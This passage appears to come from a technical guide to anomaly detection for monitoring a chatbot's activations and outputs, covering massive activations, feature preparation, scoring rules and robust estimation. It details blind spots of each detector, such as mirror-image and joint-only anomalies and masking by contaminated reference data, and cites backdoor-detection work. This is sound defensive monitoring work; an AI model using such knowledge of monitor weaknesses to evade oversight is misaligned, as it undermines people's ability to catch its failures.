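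### A few enormous coordinates

A language model's raw activations are likely to include a few values thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) documented them in many models in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. These large values barely depend on the input. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, the model broke down, but setting them to their averages made almost no difference.

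*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found massive activations in newer models too, in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 but not in OLMo 2. In Gemma 3 they exceed the range of a common 16-bit number format, so activations saved in that format can contain infinities. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes massive activations as pervasive, and traces them to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward network. When that coordinate passes a certain level, the network's output contains massive activations.

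Large coordinates can dominate a distance or similarity measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this in four early language models. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between tokens. In one layer of BERT, similarities computed without a single coordinate explained less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities. A coordinate that is large but constant pushes all cosine similarities towards 1 and has no effect on Euclidean distances, while one with a large variance dominates both. Standardising every coordinate corrected the problem.

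The Mahalanobis distance is less affected because it subtracts the means and accounts for the variances. It works poorly when the reference sample mixes different kinds of token. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 2,557 on some coordinate and the rest are close to 0. The standard deviation is then 254. Every token with the large value is 10 standard deviations from the mean, while a change of 0.5 in an ordinary token is only 0.002 standard deviations, which is too small to notice.

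Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this. In a text of 50 tokens, a first token with a value of 2,557 adds 51 to the average of that coordinate, but in a text of 500 tokens it adds only 5, so the averaged coordinate becomes a measure of text length. The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token and any others with such large values.

### Vector length and Mahalanobis++

The length of the whole vector (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) can also distort the score. If an activation has 1,024 independent, standardised, normally distributed coordinates, its length is almost always close to 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The cut-off for D² at an FPR of 1% is 1,132. If a typical vector is 10% longer for some harmless reason, its D² rises from 1,024 to 1,239 and causes a false alarm. If it is 10% shorter, its D² falls to 829, and a real anomaly would have to add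 another 303 to be flagged.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found this problem in many image classifiers. They scored each image by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. In SwinV2-B, the lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than the fitted normal distribution predicted, both between classes and within them. Images with longer vectors got higher scores, whether or not they were anomalous. This also explains why the Mahalanobis distance can fail to flag plain black images, which tend to produce short vectors.

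Müller and Hein correct this by dividing every vector by its length, in both the reference sample and new cases, before estimating the means and the covariance matrix. At an FPR of 5%, this reduced the average share of missed anomalies across 44 models from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B on one carefully cleaned test set, the share fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. (Müller and Hein count normal images as the positives, so they report the share of missed anomalies as a "false-positive rate".) Results got slightly worse for three models, two of which were vision transformers whose vector lengths were already close to what a normal distribution predicts.

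Dividing a vector by its length also discards the length, so anomalies that change only the length can no longer be detected. Keeping the logarithm of the length as a separate feature avoids this. With language models, the enormous coordinates also need to be dealt with before the division, because otherwise one or two of them largely determine the length.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

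Preparing features can't add information they lack. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a basic flaw in OOD detection with classifiers. The detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a feature-based method measures whether the input's features are far from those seen in training. They describe two ways in which these two questions can have different answers.

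The Mahalanobis distance can fail when unusual inputs have features that look like those of normal inputs. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and the distance was then tested on detecting dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier never had to tell cats from dogs, so it hadn't learned features that would separate them.

In the second, the useful features are present, but irrelevant ones obscure them. The designer can't remove the irrelevant ones without knowing what the anomalies look like.

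Li and colleagues measured the two failures using information that a real detector wouldn't have. They trained a linear classifier on labelled normal and anomalous features, and counted its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error from indistinguishable features. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on both groups together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. They counted the improvement over using all the features as error from irrelevant ones. This error averaged more than 10 percentage points, and for vision transformers it accounted for nearly all the error that a better choice of features or score could remove. A selection tuned to one set of anomalies made detection of other sets worse, so no single selection would work for all anomalies. Even the largest model they tested,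 a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of images, had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features.

The best reply is that distance from the reference sample is often the right thing to measure. Estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution requires an assumption about that distribution, and someone monitoring for unknown failures has none. Li and colleagues themselves distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which looks for cases that differ a lot from the others even if they come from the same distribution. Language models are also trained to predict text of every kind, so they probably learn many more distinctions than a classifier with three classes.

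The measurement of indistinguishable features can also be questioned, because a linear classifier can miss joint-only anomalies that have the same mean as normal cases. The reply defends the question these detectors are meant to answer, but it doesn't address the problem of irrelevant features.

A designer also cannot judge the features by how well a normal distribution fits them. Müller and Hein improved both the fit and the detection. But Li and colleagues gradually replaced one classifier's covariance matrix with one that ignores correlations, and detection improved steadily even as the fit got worse.

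### Models trained on narrow data

The narrower the training data, the more information the features are likely to lose. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers trained on a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. Information that distinguishes tissue slides from other pictures doesn't help a classifier tell one type of tissue from another, so training tends to discard it. In six of the eight domains, 64 of the 2,048 directions held more than 88% of the variance. As a result, the features of a picture from a completely different domain can be close to those of normal pictures.

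The study compared these classifiers with DINOv2, which it used without further training. The table shows the average share of normal images that the Mahalanobis distance flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies.

| Source of the features | Anomalies from another domain | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on one domain | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2, no further training | 1.1% | 81.2% |
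| DINOv2, further trained on one domain | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 with DINOv2 guidance | 13.9% | 59.1% |

DINOv2 detects foreign images almost perfectly but does worst on new classes within the domain. Further training on one domain removes most of its advantage. In the last row, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier to predict both the classes and the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate them. This helped with both kinds of anomaly, but the detector still flags 59% of normal cases, which is too many to be useful in practice.

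Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task might have a similar effect, although Yang and colleagues tested only image models. As a precaution, a designer could also run the text through the model as it was before fine-tuning and use features from both models.

### A checklist

1. List the failures the detector should catch, and make sure that each would change at least one feature or the relation between two of them. Include features of the request.
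2. Remove features that none of these failures would plausibly affect.
3. Choose the token positions, leaving out the first token and others with enormous values. If the best layer is unknown, score several layers separately and average the standardised scores.
4. Plot every output feature. Take logarithms or log-odds of skewed ones, and use a separate reference sample for events that are rare but normal.
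5. Fill in missing values from the other features, and lower the cut-off to match the number of features actually measured.
6. Compare the vector lengths with those of random draws from the fitted normal distribution. If the real lengths vary much more, scale the vectors to unit length and keep the log length as a feature.
7. Calculate all means, standard deviations and percentiles from the reference sample alone, and apply them unchanged to new cases.
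8. Plant some artificial anomalies and train a nonlinear classifier to separate them from normal cases, testing it on cases it hasn't seen. If it fails despite having plenty of labelled examples, change the features before trying another scoring rule.

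## Choosing a rule for scoring the combination

Even with well-chosen features, a detector can miss an anomaly if its scoring rule ignores the relevant information. The Mahalanobis distance uses only the means and the covariance matrix. Other rules can detect more kinds of unusual combination, but most of them need more computation, and several are worse at detecting a broken correlation.

### An anomaly that covariance can't show

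Consider an invented chatbot that speaks English and French. Three features describe each exchange:

- x is 1 if the user writes in English and −1 if the user writes in French
- y is 1 if the user wants a reply in the same language and −1 if the user wants the other language
- z is 1 if the reply is in English and −1 if it is in French

When the chatbot follows instructions, z equals x times y, so the product xyz is always 1. Only four combinations occur: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If they are equally common, every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of x and y is the average of xy, which equals the average of z, so it is 0. The same holds for the other two pairs, so D² is x² + y² + z², which is 3 for every case.

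At (−1, −1, −1), a user writes in French, asks for English and gets French. This never happens in the reference sample, but D² is still 3. Checking every pair of features wouldn't help either, because each pair of values is common. The distance to the nearest reference case reveals the anomaly, because it is 2 for this case and 0 for a normal one, which has identical copies in the sample.

The forbidden case is also the mirror image of the normal case (1, 1, 1), so D² and any other rule that gives mirror images the same score can't distinguish the two cases.

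### One Gaussian or several

The Mahalanobis distance treats the normal cases as a single Gaussian distribution. Even with 4,096 features, its covariance matrix takes up only 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. It fails when the normal cases form separate clusters. Suppose a feature averages −5 for conversational replies and 5 for replies containing code, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the groups are equally large, a case at 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score, although it is 5 standard deviations from both groups' averages.

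A designer who knows the groups can use the distance to the nearest class mean, as Müller and Hein did. For class k, with mean μ_k, the squared distance is

MD_k(x) = (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix averaged over all classes, so this class-conditional version still assumes that every class's cloud of points has the same shape.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that it often fails on unfamiliar inputs that resemble normal ones. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and tested detection on pictures from the similar CIFAR-10 set. Only the 120 directions with the most variance distinguished the two sets. The remaining directions added about the same amount to every score, and their large total obscured the difference. The proposed fix is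 the relative Mahalanobis distance:

RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD_0(x)

MD_0 uses the mean and covariance matrix of all the classes pooled together. Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute about equally to both terms, so the subtraction cancels them out. The subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. It was also tested on detecting unsupported types of request in CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. With features from BERT, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.92. After BERT was fine-tuned on the task, the plain class distance already reached 0.98 and the subtraction no longer helped.

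The cancellation can be a serious disadvantage for detecting joint-only anomalies. Suppose the harmfulness and refusal features from the earlier example correlate at 0.9 in every class, and the classes differ only in some third feature. The case (1.5, −1.5) then adds 45 to both MD_k and MD_0, so it adds nothing to the relative distance. Because the subtraction removes exactly those relations that hold in every class, a designer who uses the relative distance should keep the plain distance as a second score.

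Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give the relative distance a firmer justification. They show that, under a model with an unlimited number of possible classes, it closely tracks the log-odds that a case belongs to a known class rather than a new one. The result requires large classes with widely separated means and a shared covariance matrix. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large picture collection, failed the last condition because their matrices differed more than sampling error would explain. The paper's own models give each class its own matrix but pull it towards the shared one.

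When there are no class labels, a Gaussian mixture can estimate the groups from the data:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Each π is the share of cases in one component, each N is a Gaussian density, and the score is −log p(x). Four narrow components would detect the wrong French reply. But every component needs its own covariance matrix, and the designer has to choose the number of components. A component can stretch across the gap between two clusters if there are too few, or fit a handful of anomalies in the reference sample if there are too many.

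### Neighbours and local density

KNN scores a case by its distance to the k-th nearest reference case. It requires only that normal cases have other normal cases nearby, so it can work when they form clusters or curved shapes. It also catches the wrong French reply, provided k is small compared with the size of the reference sample.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied KNN to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, after dividing each feature vector by its length. At an FPR of 5%, KNN missed 29% of the anomalies on average, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. But the Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets of anomalies. For example, it missed 9% of pictures of house numbers, while KNN missed 28%. On the other two sets, it missed 68% and 84%, compared with 19% and 48% for KNN. The comparison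 may favour KNN, because the standard Mahalanobis distance doesn't include the division by length, which Müller and Hein later found improves it.

KNN has to keep the whole reference sample. A sample of 100,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each takes up 1.6 gigabytes. Searching it is less of a problem, since approximate methods take milliseconds even with billions of stored cases.

A bigger weakness is that KNN treats all directions alike. Suppose two features normally agree to within about 0.01, and in one case they differ by 0.3. This alone makes D about 30. But if 100 other features already put the nearest reference case at a distance of 10, the disagreement only increases that distance to 10.002. Whitening the features first fixes this. It transforms them so that they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, which increases the distance in this example to about 32. But whitening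 requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix, so KNN no longer avoids the difficulty of estimating one.

LOF allows for clusters of different densities. It defines the density around a case as the inverse of the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, then computes

LOF(x) = average density around x's neighbours / density around x

If a case is closer to a neighbour than that neighbour is to its own k-th neighbour, LOF uses the larger distance, which keeps very close pairs from having enormous densities. Normal cases have an LOF of about 1. A reference sample might contain a tight cluster of short factual answers about 0.1 apart and a loose cluster of stories about 2 apart. A case at a distance of 1 from the tight cluster is closer to its neighbours than an ordinary story is, so KNN misses it, but its LOF is about 10. LOF takes about as much compute as KNN. It can miss anomalies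 that form a cluster of more than k cases in the reference sample, because their neighbours are equally anomalous.

### Isolation forests and one-class SVMs

An isolation forest measures how quickly random cuts separate a case from the others. Each tree starts with a small sample of reference cases, typically 256. It splits them at a random value within the range of a randomly chosen feature, then splits each part the same way, up to eight levels deep. The score is 2^(−L/c), where L is the average number of cuts on the case's branch across the trees, plus an allowance for any other cases left at the end of the branch, and c is the average L expected for a sample of that size. Unusual cases have shorter branches and score closer to 1.

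This method is fast and needs no distances or covariance matrix, but each cut uses only one feature. To detect that the refusal feature is too low for a given level of harmfulness, a tree has to cut on both features along the same branch. If each branch has eight cuts, and each cut is equally likely to use any of 100 features, only about one branch in 190 includes both. The other branches test at most one of the two features, and each value is ordinary on its own.

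The forest can't detect the wrong French reply if the reference sample is clean. After cuts on two features, the remaining reference cases are identical and the tree can't divide them further, so the forbidden case ends up on the same branch as normal ones. Some variants make sloping cuts across several features at once. These can follow a correlation, but with many features a random slope is unlikely to match it.

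A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the reference sample. It flags a case when this function is negative:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

The sum combines the similarities between the case and the reference cases xᵢ, each weighted by αᵢ. Training sets the weights and the threshold ρ, subject to a limit on the share of reference cases outside the boundary. The designer chooses γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

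The result depends heavily on γ. In the chatbot example, the four normal combinations get equal total weight by symmetry. With γ = 1 and weights that add up to 1, the sum is 0.25 for a normal case and 0.014 for the forbidden one. With γ = 0.01, both sums are 0.9423. Without labelled anomalies, there is little to guide the choice of γ. Exact training is also slow for large samples, because computation grows at least with the square of the number of cases.

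### Autoencoder residuals

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a case into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The network is trained on normal cases, and a case's score is the squared difference between the case and its reconstruction, ‖x − g(f(x))‖², where f is the compressing part and g the rebuilding part. This assumes the normal cases lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features. Training can take a lot of compute, but scoring a case takes only one pass through the network.

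In the harmfulness example, a linear autoencoder that keeps one number would keep h + r and lose h − r, so its squared error is (h − r)²/2. For the case (1.5, −1.5) this is 4.5, or 45 times the normal average of 0.1. But the error is zero at (10, 10), where D² is 105, because that case is on the surface, though far from normal cases. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of the compressed numbers as a second score detects such cases.

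A linear autoencoder gives mirror images the same error, so it misses the wrong French reply. A nonlinear one could learn the four normal combinations and rebuild the forbidden case as one of them, which would leave a large error. But more flexible networks may also learn to rebuild anomalies accurately, and so miss them.

### Products of features and Gram matrices

Another approach is to make the combination a feature. In the harmfulness example, the product hr averages 0.9 and almost never falls below −0.5. A lower limit on this product alone would catch the case (1.5, −1.5), where it is −2.25.

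*SPINEX* (Naser and Naser, 2024) describes a detector that compares cases by distance and can include the product of every pair of features as additional features. It ranked first among 22 detectors on synthetic datasets and seventh on real ones.

Products of pairs can even reveal a relation among three features, if the detector scores them jointly. In the chatbot example, xy is 1 in half of the normal cases and −1 in the other half, so a limit on xy alone is useless. But xy always equals z in normal cases, and in the forbidden case xy is 1 and z is −1. The Mahalanobis distance on the longer list therefore detects it easily. (The designer first has to add a small amount to each variance, because a covariance matrix with a perfect correlation has no inverse.)

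The difficulty is the number of products. There are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples with 100 features, and 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples with 4,096.

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, scored pairs of features in image classifiers. A layer of such a classifier has n channels, each holding one value for every position in the picture. With the channels as the rows of a matrix F, the Gram matrix of order p is

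Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

The powers and the root apply to each entry separately. At order 1, the entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their values. Higher orders give more weight to the largest values. The detector records the lowest and highest value of each entry among training images of the predicted class. It then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside those limits, so it applies separate thresholds to joint features. To save time, Sastry and Oore used the sum of each row, which reduced n(n + 1)/2 numbers to n and barely changed the results.

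For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the method detected 98% of house-number pictures at a false positive rate of 5%, while the Mahalanobis distance detected 88%. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which are more similar to CIFAR-10, the method detected only 33%, while the Mahalanobis distance detected 42%.

It isn't clear that the pairs account for the method's success. Sastry and Oore also tried the diagonal entries alone, each of which involves a single channel. These detected 95.4% of anomalies on average, compared with 95.6% for the pairs, excluding the difficult comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The pairs had a clearer advantage when the detector used means and variances instead of the lowest and highest values, detecting 90.1% of anomalies compared with 86.6% for the diagonal entries.

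Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, adapted the method to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. They set the limits for each entry from its median and its typical deviation from the median. A single Gaussian for all the entries would have been impractical with only 30 clean images per class, and about 60% of the features they tested failed a test of normality. On triggers that vary from image to image, Beatrix reached an F1 score (which combines precision and TPR) of 91%, compared with 37% for the best earlier method. Orders above 4 brought no further improvement, and going from order 1 to 9 raised the time per image from 9 to 79 microseconds.

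Both methods would miss the wrong French reply if the three features were used as the channels. Reversing every sign leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the forbidden case has the same matrix as (1, 1, 1).

### Why even an exact density can rank cases wrongly

A normalising flow estimates the density of normal cases without assuming a particular shape. It is a network f that transforms each case reversibly, trained so that the transformed cases follow a standard normal distribution. The density then follows from

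log p(x) = log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det J(x)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. In principle a flow can capture any continuous relation between features, given enough data and training. But low density isn't always a good definition of "unusual".

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures the features. In the earlier example, the median reply length was 200 tokens. On the log scale, the density at 20 tokens is 7% of the density at the median. Measured in tokens, it is 71%, because short lengths lie closer together on that scale. The same 20-token reply is therefore rare on the log scale but nearly typical on the token scale.

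Linear transformations such as standardising multiply every density by the same factor and preserve the ranking, but nonlinear ones can change it almost without limit. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible transformation that alters only one coordinate and makes the density of every case equal its score. The paper also shows that a transformation can exchange the densities of a normal case and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

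*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) showed that trained detectors can fail when the features are transformed. The normal cases had two independent bell-curve features, and the anomalies had both features shifted by 1 standard deviation. An autoencoder and a normalising flow both detected the anomalies reasonably well. Both failed when each value was replaced by its percentile, because normal cases are then equally dense everywhere. After another transformation, based on the hyperbolic tangent, both detectors ranked the anomalies as more normal than the normal cases.

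For features such as length, there are good reasons to take logarithms, so it is fair to object that no designer would choose the strange transformations in Le Lan and Dinh's proofs. The objection is less convincing for activations, because their coordinates are a by-product of training the model to predict text. Avoiding densities does not solve the problem, because distances to neighbours and reconstruction errors also depend on the coordinates. Only the Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by every reversible linear transformation.

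### Comparing with a background model

A better reply is to score a case by the ratio of two densities, p(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ describes a wider background. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. Le Lan and Dinh consider this more promising, but point out that choosing the background amounts to guessing how the anomalies are distributed. That guess is at least explicit, unlike the assumption about coordinates that it replaces.

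The relative Mahalanobis distance is a ratio of this kind, with all the classes pooled as the background. Ren and colleagues also tried flows in place of Gaussians on CIFAR-100. Without a background, the flow had an AUROC of 0.76 and the Gaussian 0.75. The ratio of two flows reached 0.78 and the ratio of two Gaussians 0.81, so in this test adding the background helped more than the flow's extra flexibility.

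For joint-only anomalies, a natural background has the same distribution for each feature but no dependence between features. The ratio is then the copula density c, the factor that carries all the dependence. In the simplest version, the Gaussian copula, the designer converts each feature to a bell curve and computes, apart from a constant,

−2 log c = D² − (sum of squared z-scores)

This score is 40.5 for the case (1.5, −1.5) and −5.9 for (2.5, 2.5), so it flags the broken relation but not the pair of high values that belong together. It takes no more computation than the Mahalanobis distance but, like that distance, captures only correlations. Vine copulas can model more complicated relations, but their usual simplified form assumes that the dependence between two features stays the same whatever the value of a third. In the chatbot example, x and z always agree when y is 1 and disagree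 when y is −1, so this form would miss the wrong French reply too.

A detector can also learn the ratio directly. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a clean reference sample from a mixed sample containing 10% anomalies, and it performed equally well in all three coordinate systems. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPARKER, a version for anomalies that are much rarer and lie among the normal cases. SPARKER uses a few bell-shaped bumps that move during training to regions where a batch of new cases and the clean reference differ in density. It gives a p-value for the whole batch, and the bumps show where to look. A single case in the middle of the normal range can't reveal a difference in density, so the approach is better suited to reviewing stored logs than to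 judging each reply.

### Which rule to try

*ADBench* found no unsupervised detector that was best across datasets, so a sensible first step is to compare the Mahalanobis distance and KNN on planted anomalies. The table lists cases where another method may be worth trying.

| Situation | Rule to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud of normal cases with linear relations | Mahalanobis distance | misses gaps and curved relations |
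| Known classes or types of request | class-conditional distance, plus the relative version | the relative version cancels relations shared by all classes |
| Unknown clusters, few features | Gaussian mixture | wrong number of components |
| Irregular shapes, large reference sample | KNN on whitened features | memory, poorly estimated covariance |
| Clusters of very different density | LOF | anomalies that form their own cluster |
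| Extreme values on several features, little computing time | isolation forest | misses broken correlations |
| Small reference sample with an irregular boundary | one-class SVM | sensitive to γ |
| Many features that depend on a few underlying quantities | autoencoder error, plus distance in the compressed space | may rebuild anomalies too well |
| Complicated relations, very large reference sample | ratio of two normalising flows | costly, and depends on the background |
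| Skewed features, interest only in the combination | copula density | simple copulas miss three-way relations |
| A suspected relation among a few known features | Mahalanobis distance with products added | the number of products grows quickly |
| A batch with rare anomalies inside the normal range | learned density ratio | needs a clean reference and many cases |

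## When the reference data already contain anomalies

All of these rules estimate what is normal from the reference sample, and few designers can be sure that their sample contains no anomalies. A year of a chatbot's conversations probably includes some of the failures that the detector should catch. If such failures make up more than a few per cent of the sample, a detector that uses the ordinary mean and covariance matrix can miss them completely. Robust estimators can prevent this as long as the majority of cases are normal, because they fit that majority and give little or no weight to the rest.

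### Masking and swamping

Suppose a share ε of the reference sample consists of anomalies that all sit at one point. Let q be the D² that this point would get from a fit to the normal cases alone, and let δ be the vector from the normal cases' mean to the point. The anomalies pull the fitted mean towards themselves, which shortens their deviation from δ to (1 − ε)δ. They also change the covariance matrix from Σ to

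(1 − ε)Σ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

The last term adds variance in exactly the direction in which the anomalies stand out. Putting both changes into the formula for the squared Mahalanobis distance gives

D² = (1 − ε)q / (1 + εq)

As q grows, the score approaches (1 − ε)/ε but never exceeds it. With ε at 10% the limit is 9, so even a point a million standard deviations away scores less than 9. Once ε is above about 12%, the limit is below the two-feature cut-off of 7.4, and the detector can't flag the point however far away it is. A new case at the same point gets the same score, so the detector will miss future anomalies of this kind too.

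Anomalies in the reference sample can make anomalous cases look normal, which is called masking, or make normal cases look anomalous, which is called swamping. Both occur in the earlier example, in which the features for harmfulness and refusal correlate at 0.9. The table shows what happens when a growing share of the reference sample is at (1.5, −1.5). The cut-off is about 7.38.

| Share of anomalies | Fitted correlation | D² of the anomaly (1.5, −1.5) | D² of the normal case (2.5, 2.5) |
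|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 45 | 6.58 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 30.7 | 6.65 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 13.2 | 6.96 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 7.36 | 7.40 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 3.60 | 8.45 |

When anomalies make up 10% of the reference data, the detector narrowly misclassifies both cases. The normal case scores higher than before because h + r is zero for every anomaly. This lowers the variance of h + r in the sample, so high values of both features together look rarer.

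The overall false-positive rate doesn't reveal the problem. With 10% contamination, it falls from 2.5% to about 1.2% because the anomalies greatly increase the variance of h − r. Nearly all the remaining false alarms are cases in which both features are high or both are low.

With more features, the cut-off is higher, so masking takes less contamination. With 100 features and the cut-off of 135.8 from the earlier example, anomalies at a single point are masked if they make up 0.73% of the reference data. Real anomalies would be more spread out. If they vary around a common point as much as normal cases vary around their mean, at least half of them are masked when they make up 2.6% of the data.

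### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can make its result arbitrarily wrong. A single bad case can do this to a mean, so the mean's breakdown point is practically zero. The median's breakdown point is one half, so even if 49% of the values are enormous, the median still lies within the range of the normal ones.

Separate thresholds are easy to protect against anomalies in the reference data. The designer can replace each feature's mean with its median, and its standard deviation with a multiple of the median distance from that median. A joint score also needs a robust estimate of how the features vary together, which is much harder to get. An estimated covariance matrix can break down because its largest variance in any direction grows without limit, which hides anomalies in that direction, or because its smallest shrinks to zero,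 which makes tiny normal deviations look very large.

Without outside knowledge, no method can reliably identify the anomalies if they may make up more than half of the reference data. Suppose 60% of the cases form one cluster and 40% form another. The data are the same whether the larger cluster is normal or anomalous, so a method that uses only the data must give the same answer in both situations and be wrong in one of them. Knowing the date of a faulty software update, or having a few verified cases, could show which cluster is anomalous.

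Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, state this limit for affine equivariant estimators, meaning that shifting, rescaling or linearly mixing the features changes the estimates in the same way. They also cite a remark in an older textbook that having 10% outliers is quite common, so a breakdown point of 25% is usually enough.

### The minimum covariance determinant

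The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, is a widely used robust replacement for the mean and covariance matrix. It uses the h of n cases whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid that the matrix describes, so these h cases are the most tightly packed.

With 59 cases and an h of 44 there are already about 40 trillion possible subsets, far too many to check. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe a fast approximate algorithm:

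1. Choose h, which can be anything from about half of n up to n.
2. Draw p + 1 cases at random, where p is the number of features, and compute their mean and covariance matrix. Measure the distance of all n cases from this fit and keep the h closest.
3. Refit the mean and covariance matrix to those h cases, measure all n distances again, and keep the h closest. This step can never increase the determinant.
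4. Do step 3 twice for each of many random starts. Continue with the ten that have the lowest determinants until they stop changing, and keep the best.
5. Multiply the covariance matrix by a consistency factor, because the most central cases vary less than normal cases as a whole. With two features and h at 75% of n, the factor is 1.86.
6. Drop every case whose D² exceeds the 97.5% cut-off, then compute the mean and covariance matrix from all the others, with a second, smaller correction. This is the reweighting step.

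In the example with 10% contamination, a large sample and h at 75% of n, the final D² is about 43 for the anomaly and 6.3 for the normal case. Both are close to their values without contamination, so the detector again classifies both correctly.

A smaller h protects against more anomalies but uses less of the data. The breakdown point is roughly (n − h)/n, so it is 50% when h is half of n and 25% when h is three quarters of n. With ten features and h at half of n, the variances from step 5 have an efficiency of only 20.5%, which means that they are about as precise as ordinary variances from a clean sample one fifth the size. Raising h to 75% of n increases the efficiency to 45.9%. Reweighting raises these two efficiencies to 82% and 88% without lowering the breakdown point, so the smaller h then loses little precision. With two features it loses more, since the efficiency with h at half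 of n is only 45.5% even after reweighting.

Data on 59 Italian wines of one type show what a robust fit can reveal. With all 13 chemical measurements, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance flags no wine at all, while the distance based on the MCD shows seven that clearly stand out. With only two of the measurements, malic acid and proline, the ordinary correlation is −0.37 and the robust one is 0.10. The apparent relation between the two came entirely from a few outliers. (Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five cases per feature, and the full wine data fall slightly short of this.)

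Masking also hid a fault at a Philips factory that made metal parts for television sets. Engineers measured nine characteristics of 677 parts, and the ordinary distances showed only a few isolated outliers. The robust distances showed that parts 491 to 565, 11% of the sample, deviated strongly as a group. If these 75 parts had all had identical measurements, their ordinary D² could not have exceeded 8, which is below the cut-off of 19 for nine characteristics.

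A robust fit can also flag a legitimate minority. In a survey of 132,402 objects in the sky, the robust distances separated a majority, mostly stars, from a second group, mostly galaxies. A chatbot's French conversations could stand out from a mainly English sample in the same way. The designer should look at some members of such a group before treating it as contamination. If they are normal, the designer should give the group its own reference sample.

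The MCD also assumes that normal cases form a roughly elliptical cloud. It can misclassify cases when the data are skewed, as insurance claims often are (Avanzi, Lavender and colleagues, 2022, *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving*). Taking logarithms of skewed features before fitting the MCD reduces this problem.

Random starts become impractical with many features. With 13 features, each start draws 14 cases. If 25% of the cases are anomalies, all 14 are normal 1.8% of the time, so a few hundred starts should include several clean ones. With 100 features, the chance of a clean start is about one in four trillion. A start that includes a few anomalies can still lead to a good fit, and one version of the MCD doesn't use random starts. The MCD also needs more than twice as many cases as features. A regularised version, which combines the MCD with shrinkage,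 can be used when there are fewer.

### Filtering estimators for many dimensions

With thousands of features, a group of anomalies can move the mean a long way even if none of them is unusually far from it. Suppose normal cases have 4,096 independent, standardised coordinates, so each case is about 64 (the square root of 4,096) from the mean. If 10% of the sample consists of anomalies that are also 64 from that mean, but all in the same direction, they move the sample mean by 6.4. Removing the most distant cases doesn't help, because the anomalies are no more distant than the rest.

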